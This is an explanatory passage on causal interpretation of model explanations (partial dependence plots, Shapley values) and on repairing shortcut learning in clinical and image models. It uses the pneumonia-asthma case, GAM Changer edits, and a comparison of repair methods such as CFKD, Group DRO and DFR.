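Including a feature that x affects also changes what the plot means. Zhao and Hastie trained models on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices were generally higher further from the city's employment centres, but the curves from a random forest fell with distance. Both patterns may be real, because areas near these centres may have more crime, which lowers prices, but buyers will pay more to live near them if crime and everything else are equal. The curves hold those other features fixed, so they leave out any effect of distance that passes through crime. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects. Its proposed alternative uses a causal model to work out how changing one feature would alter the others, then gives the altered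 data to the black box.

In the plots for air pollution from the same housing data, prices hardly changed until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie argue that pollution probably does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the age of the houses, so the plots could show its total effect. But they leave open whether the drop is causal or due to confounding that the other features do not block, and say that these plots should not replace a trial or a carefully designed observational study.

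### Suppressor variables

A model can also predict better by using a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One sensor records a signal plus some noise, x1 = s + d, and another records only the noise, x2 = d. The model recovers the signal exactly as x1 − x2, so both features get weights of equal size, although x2 contains no information about the signal. A feature like x2 is called a suppressor variable because it helps the model suppress noise in another feature.

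Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient has a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Her reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the grams of carbohydrate she ate and Y is 1 if she has diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 130. If she ate 20 grams, we would expect 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so the probability of diabetes is over 99%. If she ate 100 grams, we would expect 125 without it and 165 with it, and the probability is below 0.1%.

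A good model therefore needs breakfast as an input, and conventional Shapley values show that more carbohydrate lowers the predicted risk. This happens because glucose is a collider. Both breakfast and diabetes raise it, so using it as a feature creates a negative association between them. Without the glucose reading, the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever she ate, so it would be wrong to conclude from the Shapley values that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

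Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give suppressors any importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines an important feature as one with a statistical association with the outcome. By that definition, breakfast should score zero, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises many popular methods for giving suppressors importance. But a score of zero would mislead someone debugging the model, because changing the breakfast entry can reverse the diagnosis. A nonzero score correctly describes the model and is wrong only if it is read as a description of diabetes.

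Scoring each feature by itself would avoid the problem with suppressors, but Martin and Haufe object that some features are informative only in combination. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much information a feature gives about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. If a laboratory could fix the glucose reading at 130, the reading would no longer depend on the patient, so knowing about breakfast would not help predict diabetes, and breakfast would get a score of zero. The calculation requires a causal graph, and it still does not identify causes. The glucose reading keeps a positive score because it is a sign of diabetes, although lowering it would not cure anyone.

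Causes, effects and suppressors can have weights of similar size in a model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) fitted a linear model to simulated data with five features and got weights of 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. Only the first two features cause the outcome. The weights are what we would expect if the last two were effects of the outcome and the third were a suppressor for one of them. The model explained 94% of the variation, so its accuracy didn't reveal that three of its features weren't causes.

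### Causal readings of Shapley values

Shapley values come in two versions. The marginal version fills in missing features from randomly chosen patients, while the conditional version uses only patients who match on the known features. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", which introduced SHAP, defined SHAP values using the conditional version and used the marginal version as a convenient approximation.

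Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right quantity. They distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Entering a different number is an intervention on the model that leaves the other entries unchanged. The average output after do(entry = x) is therefore the average over random patients, whatever causes what in the real world. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use this method by default.

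Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that for two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the values we would get if the first feature caused the second and those we would get if the second caused the first. He concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. The marginal version uses impossible patients, which he regards as a practical problem.

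His conclusion is too strong for someone who wants to know which features carry information in the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defends conditioning for that purpose. A feature that the model ignores can then rightly get a nonzero score, but in debugging that score would be a false alarm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values say which version they used. *Null importance* (2026) points out that even a score of zero means something different in each version.

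#### Adding the real causal graph

Neither version accounts for how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) argues that explanations should. In its example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. The marginal version gives the same explanation for the predictions on a 13°C day in autumn and a 13°C day in winter, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

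Suppose the average temperature is 11°C over the year, 15°C in autumn and 5°C in winter, and each degree adds 100 rentals to the prediction. Both days are 13°C, so the model predicts 200 rentals above average for each. For the winter day, if we set the season first, the expected temperature falls by 6 degrees, which lowers the prediction by 600 rentals, and the actual temperature then adds 800. If we set the temperature first, it adds 200 and the season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −300 for the season and +500 for the temperature. For the autumn day, the same method gives +200 for the season and 0 for the temperature.

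If the two features were instead correlated because of a common cause, setting one would not change the other, so a feature the model ignored would get no credit. The conditional version treats both cases the same way.

These values better match how people explain events, but they measure a feature's effect on the model's prediction, not on the number of bicycles people rent. In the subscription example, ad spend would still get a positive score, because changing it changes the prediction. Supplying the right causal graph for the features doesn't correct a model that has learned the wrong relationship with the outcome.

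The method can also fail to produce scores. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a model whose features include a person's credit and whether a credit check failed. A check can fail only if the person has bad credit. To score a man's failed check, the method sets the check to "failed" and draws his credit at random. Some draws combine good credit with a failed check, and the model has no defined output for that combination, so none of his three features gets a score.

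Finally, computing the scores requires a causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns one from the data, but observed data usually fit more than one graph, so the scores depend on assumptions in the learning procedure that a user may never see.

### Predict the risk under a stated treatment

For a treatment decision, building a model for the causal question is more direct than extracting causes from a model built for something else. For triage, the model would estimate a patient's risk of death if she does not get intensive care, written P(death | features, do(no intensive care)). Van Geloven and colleagues call such estimates "predictions under interventions" and say that developers should name the treatment decision before they start.

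van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, illustrate the next step with the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to have surgery and also die sooner, so the model has to adjust for age. A genetic variant might also affect survival, but if doctors did not know about it when they chose the treatment, it is not a confounder. The model may include it to tailor the prediction, but the estimate of the treatment's effect is valid without it.

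Once a model contains the treatment and all its confounders, and nothing that the treatment affects, we can enter each treatment option in turn and compare the predictions. In the severity example, intensive care lowers the risk of death from 30% to 15% for a severe case and from 4% to 2% for a mild one, so severe cases should get priority for it.

We can compare treatments for a whole group by averaging these predictions over the group, a method called G-computation. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* also lists inverse probability weighting, which reaches the same result by counting each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Out of 100 patients, 40 severe and 5 mild cases get intensive care. Each severe case had an 80% chance of getting it and counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, while each mild case had a 10% chance and counts as 1/0.1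 = 10. The weighted group has 50 of each, and its death rate with care is 8.5%, as before. The five mild cases make up half of the weighted group, so the estimate depends heavily on very few patients.

For treatment strategies that continue over time, *Prediction Under Interventions* defines the prediction target as a patient's risk of an event before a given date if she never starts treatment, or if she starts now and continues. It applies this definition to allocating donor livers.

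#### Would adding care as a feature fix the pneumonia model?

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) suggests adding a feature for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist. The retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk of death.

Adding a feature for intensive care answers the triage question only if nothing outside the model affects both the doctors' choice to give that care and the outcome. At the invented triage hospital, the model would learn separate death rates for patients with and without intensive care. Asthma would then look dangerous, and entering "no intensive care" would give the correct figures for triage. The model would learn the same rates at the second invented hospital, where the records are identical but intensive care has no effect, and there the figures for triage would be wrong.

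A recent specialist visit is also only a rough indicator of intensive care. If many patients with asthma get better care without such a visit, the asthma term will still include part of the benefit of that care. Accounting for these visits helps test whether care could explain the term, but it is not enough to make the model safe for triage.

Training only on untreated patients does not avoid these problems, because untreated patients may also differ from those whose treatment is still undecided. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

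*Making predictions under interventions* acknowledges that using past data to validate a model that predicts risk under a stated treatment also depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### Trials, natural experiments and sensitivity analysis

Randomisation removes the need for most of these assumptions. If a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, nothing else can affect both the treatment and the outcome. The subscription company could learn the effect of discounts by varying them at random for some customers. For medical risk models, van Geloven and colleagues observe that ordinary predictive methods give the right answer only on trial data. But trials have strict entry criteria and small samples, so they may provide little evidence about an 80-year-old with three other diseases.

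An existing trial can also test a rule for choosing treatments. Suppose a trial had assigned intensive care at random in the severity example, and the rule to test is "intensive care for severe cases only". Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe averaging the outcomes of the patients whose random assignment matched the rule. These are severe cases given intensive care, of whom 15% die, and mild cases not given it, of whom 4% die. The rule would therefore give a death rate of 9.5%, compared with 10.9% under the hospital's current practice.

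This assumes that doctors would follow the rule. A cluster randomised trial of access to the model shows what happens when they can ignore it. The trial cannot directly test the predicted risk under each treatment, because doctors still choose which treatment each patient gets. If a cluster trial is cheap, van Amsterdam and colleagues think it may be enough to build an ordinary risk model and test whether using it helps. If a trial is expensive or unethical, they prefer a model that predicts outcomes under interventions, because the effects of using it are easier to foresee.

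When an experiment is impossible, part of the variation in treatment may still be close to random. Dillon and colleagues mention three designs for such natural experiments, including regression discontinuity, which is used with treatment thresholds, and instrumental variables, which use something that nudges people towards a treatment. Say the company emails a random half of its customers about a new product feature. Of the customers who got the email, 30% use the feature and 54% renew. Of the rest, 10% use it and 50% renew. The email persuaded 20 in 100 customers to try the feature and led 4 in 100 to renew, so the feature raised renewal by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, among the customers the email persuaded. This is correct only if the email had no other effect on renewal, such as reminding people that their subscription was about to expire.

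The third design, difference-in-differences, suits a change that reaches some places before others. Suppose the renewal rate rises from 60% to 66% in a region with a new discount and from 60% to 62% in a region without it. The discount's estimated effect is 4 percentage points, assuming both regions' rates would have changed by the same amount without the discount.

If no such variation exists, a sensitivity analysis can at least show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. At the hospital that did not record severity, 13.6% of patients with intensive care died, compared with 8.7% of the others. A hidden condition present in 89% of the intensive care patients and 18% of the others would explain the whole difference if it multiplied the risk of death by 1.9. If it multiplied the risk by more than that, intensive care would be saving lives. A doctor who knows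 that severe pneumonia is many times as deadly as mild pneumonia would not accept the original figures as evidence that intensive care does harm.

The same calculation is possible for the real pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the odds of death by about 20%. Suppose an aspect of severity missing from the database tripled the risk of death, and that 30% of the inpatients with asthma had it, compared with 50% of the others. That alone would make the death rate 20% lower among patients with asthma, even if neither the disease nor better care helped them. Nobody has shown that such a difference existed in those hospitals, but one of this size is plausible if doctors admitted patients with asthma as a precaution.

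## Repair the model and check the repair

Nobody has settled why asthma lowers the predicted risk in the pneumonia model, but the model's owners still have to decide what to do about it. Their options, from the smallest change to the largest, are to edit the asthma term, drop the asthma feature, change the training data, change the training objective, or refuse to use the model for triage.

### Edit the term or drop the feature

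Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting a term to zero doesn't change the other terms, and it leaves the average score unchanged because the training program centres every term.

Setting the term to zero requires only a judgement that its present value is unsafe, whereas redrawing it also requires a replacement value. At the invented triage hospital, asthma lowers the log-odds of death by 0.46 under current care, but would raise them by 0.61 if nobody got intensive care. The second figure is correct only if the doctors' choice of whom to admit to intensive care was unrelated to the patients' risk.

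An edit can also miss part of the fault. In the pneumonia model, asthma also counts towards the number-of-diseases term, so the editor has to check that term too.

An obvious alternative is to drop the feature and retrain. If 10% of the invented hospital's patients have asthma, a model without the feature predicts a 10.8% risk for everyone. This removes the wrong ranking, but the model still underestimates the 20% risk that patients with asthma face without intensive care. Suppose the hospital sees 10,000 patients and can give 1,800 of them intensive care, as it does now.

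| Who gets the 1,800 places | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody with asthma (original model) | 1,136 |
| Patients drawn by lot (model without asthma) | 1,125 |
| Patients the doctors choose now | 1,082 |
| Everyone with asthma, then others by lot | 1,076 |

Dropping the feature prevents 11 deaths, but the hospital would do better with no model at all.

Features correlated with the dropped one can also carry its information. For example, the real pneumonia data include wheezing. Suppose 80% of patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 10% of the others, and wheezing predicts death only through its correlation with asthma. A model retrained without asthma would then predict a 9.4% risk of death for patients who wheeze and 11.1% for the rest, so most patients with asthma would again rank as low-risk. With several such features, a model could infer the diagnosis almost perfectly, and there would no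 longer be an asthma term for a reader to notice.

It is usually better to keep the feature during training and set its term to zero afterwards. If the feature is asthma, its term accounts for the effect of asthma during training, so the wheezing term is unlikely to absorb that effect.

### Who may edit, and on what evidence

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free tool that shows a GAM's curves in a web browser and lets people redraw them. A user can flatten part of a curve, join two points with a straight line, set a term to zero, or make a curve rise steadily with as little change as possible.

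*GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes edits to a GAM trained on the 14,199 pneumonia patients. A machine learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. They set the asthma term to zero and replaced the jump in risk at age 86 with a straight line from 81 to 87. The predicted risk also fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The paper reports that two black-box models trained on the same data had the same drop, but it was harder to see in them.

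The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and in subgroups. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into it, 28 were in the age range of the last edit, and the edit turned two correct predictions into false alarms. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The edit mostly affected women, who live longer than men.

These figures help catch accidents, but they can't show whether an edit is right. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so accuracy on them partly measures agreement with the pattern the editors wanted to remove. A correct repair of the asthma term should make the model fit these records slightly worse.

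Wang and colleagues call the asthma edit conservative because asthma should arguably raise the predicted risk above average. The editors made all three changes to protect patients who might otherwise miss care. But if intensive care is scarce, giving one group higher priority leaves fewer places for others.

In a second case, a physician edited a sepsis model trained on data from 26,564 children. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted less risk at very low blood pressures. Few children had such readings, and many of the readings were probably errors, but the physician raised the predicted risk anyway, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger. An edit therefore depends on values as well as medical knowledge. Redrawing curves cannot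 fix another problem with the sepsis model, which learned to predict whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, not whether the child had it.

Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to change. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, which five participants thought made sense because such people have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One did not want to punish people for having no debt, and the other wanted scores to fall steadily as debt rose and expected other features to account for inexperience. Another participant wanted to consult finance experts first. One of those who raised the scores warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

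GAM Changer records every edit and lets users explain or reverse it. This makes edits easier to audit, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent careless or malicious ones. Edits to a medical model should at least have approval from a clinician who knows how the hospital treats the affected patients and from a developer who has checked which other terms carry the same information. The record should include the evidence that the old value is unsafe and, separately, the evidence for the new value, which is often much weaker.

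### Change the training data

A neural network has no asthma term to edit, so Caruana and colleagues mention two ways of changing its training data instead. Developers could leave out patients with asthma, but the network would then give a new patient with asthma the same risk as anybody else, which is 11.2% in the invented hospital. Or they could relabel all patients with asthma as deaths. The network would then send all of them to hospital, but its output would no longer be a probability of death.

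Changing the data works better when the cue is irrelevant to the task, such as the background in a bird photograph. Suppose a training set has 392 waterbirds on water and 8 on land, and the reverse for landbirds. Counting each of the rarer pictures 49 times stops the background from predicting the label. This weighting requires knowing the background of every picture, and a large network can still memorise the 16 rare ones.

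Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), applies the same idea to a trained network. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the output weights on a set with equal numbers from each group. The smallest group limits this set, here to 32 pictures.

Counterfactual data augmentation creates the missing cases. A developer can paste a waterbird onto a land background and keep the label "waterbird", so that the background stops being useful. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) automates this:

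1. A generative model changes each training image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the classifier must have responded to something irrelevant, so the image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

CFKD works without prior labels for the cue, but it requires a teacher who can judge artificial images and a generator that makes realistic ones.

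### Change what training rewards

Group-robust training, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If the loss is 0.1 for 98% of the images and 2.0 for the other 2%, the average is only 0.14, so ordinary training has little left to gain, but Group DRO still has a loss of 2.0 to reduce. The method needs group labels for all training images. It also needs strong limits on memorisation, because a network that memorises the rare group has no loss left to reduce on that group.

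Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues built on their linear example, needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, but no labels for the cue. A common version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (d R_e(w · f) / dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the model's outputs by some number other than 1 would improve its predictions in one of the environments.

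Suppose the cause X1 in the linear example has variance 1. The best multiplier for predicting Y from the laboratory reading X2 alone is 0.89 at the first hospital and 0.33 at the one with the cruder test. No single multiplier is best at both, so a model that relies on X2 is penalized. The best multiplier for X1 is 1 at both hospitals.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on book reviews, news articles and film plots. The researchers added shortcuts that were stronger in one half of the training data than in the other, then reversed them in the test data. The method beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it gave up a useful cue.

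The method cannot detect a shortcut that is equally strong everywhere. If every hospital sends nine in ten patients with asthma to intensive care, asthma will look like a stable predictor. If the rate varies between hospitals, the penalty may reduce the model's reliance on asthma, but at best this has the same result as dropping the feature.

Attribution penalties use the explanation methods described earlier. A person marks the irrelevant part of each image, such as the hospital's token, and training penalizes high attribution scores there. The developer has to know what the cue is and where it appears. Training can also lower the scores without making the output depend less on the cue, so a heat map that no longer highlights the cue is poor evidence that the repair worked.

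Developers also penalize a model's weights to reduce its reliance on shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that these penalties can suppress real causes along with shortcuts. Suppose a cause and a shortcut always have the same value, and their weights must add up to 2. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights is the same however the 2 is divided between them, so the shortcut may get all of it. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is lowest when each weight is 1, so the shortcut gets half the total.

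### A comparison of five repairs

Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares five repairs under difficult but realistic conditions. The researchers used five image collections, each with two classes and one known cue:

| Collection | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
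| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour tint of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | How mature is the ovarian follicle? | Size |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. Each version had only 800 training and 200 validation images, so the rarest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They used Follicles, a real medical collection of 1,507 images, unchanged.

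The researchers trained an ordinary network on each version, then tried to repair it with DFR, Group DRO, CFKD and two methods from the ClArC family. Both first find the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the cue, much as TCAV does. P-ClArC then gives every image the same value along that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

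The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | **88.3** | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | **81.0** | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | **51.2** | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
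| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | **84.4** | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | **55.8** | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | **67.9** | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | **68.7** | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | **75.6** | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | **70.8** |
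| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four, and its overall lead over RR-ClArC was small. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not find out why, partly because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

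The comparison also favoured CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. DFR works best with images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. The network already classified these correctly in most cases, so DFR had almost no error left to learn from. Both researchers had also worked on CFKD before, so a replication by another group would be useful.

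#### Group labels from SpRAy

Real datasets seldom have labels for the cue, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine cases. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one small group in Smiling belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand, knowing what cue to look for. A developer who did not know the cue would probably do worse.

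Poor group labels can make an otherwise effective repair harmful. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true labels but 38.6% with labels from SpRAy, which is lower than the unrepaired network's 42.1%.

#### Choosing settings with two images

Most of these methods have settings to choose, such as which layer to change or how strong a penalty to apply. Delzer and Bender usually chose the settings with the best average group accuracy on the validation images, but the rarest groups had only two images each. A bad repair that classifies 40% of a rare group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such repairs and their results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks perfect on that group.

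The ClArC methods were the most vulnerable because the researchers searched many combinations of settings for them. For Follicles with SpRAy's labels, the validation score barely predicted how well RR-ClArC would do on the test images. Group DRO had fewer settings to tune and gave steadier results. When rare cases are this scarce, adding a few to the validation set may help more than a more sophisticated repair.

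#### Why other benchmarks found no advantage

Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks in which ordinary training matched or beat specialised methods. One is WILDS, a 2021 collection of tasks with natural shifts in the data, for example between hospitals. Grunenwald and colleagues report that invariant risk minimization and several other methods had no consistent advantage on WILDS.

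These results are compatible with the gains in the table. Delzer and Bender studied one known, very strong cue, and some of their unrepaired networks failed on nearly every image in the worst group, which left much room for improvement. In natural data, the cue may be weaker or unknown, the available environments may not vary in the relevant way, and a model may fail at a new site for reasons other than a shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a similar contrast in natural language inference, where invariant risk minimization helped little when the environments were genres of text, but more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. A developer should therefore compare any specialised repair with an ordinary model given the same tuning effort and additional data.

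### Refuse the use

None of these repairs makes the model predict the risk of death without intensive care, which is what doctors need to know for triage. If the hospital cannot build a model that predicts risk under a stated treatment, it should not use this one to decide who gets intensive care. An insurer could still use the original version for its forecasts.

A narrower refusal is to leave patients with asthma to the doctors and use the model for everyone else. This works only if the asthma term is the model's only fault, and the real model has similar terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain. Refusing to use the model can also harm patients, since doctors without it make mistakes too, so the model should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get.

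### Check the repair

A tester should first rerun the tests that exposed the fault on the repaired model, using new cases. If she found the fault by pasting a hospital's token into X-rays, she should repeat the edit and its control on images that were not used in the repair. If the prediction flips on none of 60 images, the true flip rate could still be as high as 5%. If the repair used edited images, she should make the test images by a different method, because the model may have learned only to ignore that kind of edit.

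For the pneumonia model, the tester should change the asthma entry and the disease count together and confirm that the predicted risk no longer falls. If the developers retrained the model, she should also compare its predictions for equally ill patients with and without asthma, in case wheezing or another feature now serves as a proxy for asthma.

Accuracy on data like the original will often drop, as it did for Grunenwald and colleagues. If it doesn't, the cue may have added little, or the model may still get the same information from another feature.

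A repair can also leave room for a second shortcut, as when Lee's drone policy stopped copying its last command and copied its velocity instead. Delzer and Bender found two possible second shortcuts by accident. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital contained a black bar, and in the symmetric version all of them were in the same class. In the Blond images, SpRAy tended to group people by background colour instead of sex. A network that can no longer use the hospital's tint or the person's sex might use the bar or the background colour instead. The tester therefore needs to repeat the open-ended search for cues on the repaired model, as well as the test for the old cue.

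Someone has to keep monitoring the model after release, which is why Wang and colleagues planned to follow their edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Retraining on new records can undo an edit, so the hospital should repeat the checks after every update.

Monitoring should also track the care each group gets, because a mistake takes longer to show up in deaths. At the invented hospital, withdrawing intensive care from patients with asthma would raise their death rate from 7.4% to 20%, or from about four deaths to ten among the first 50 patients. The change in care would be obvious much sooner, because if nine in ten of these patients normally go to intensive care, the chance that three in a row do not is one in a thousand.
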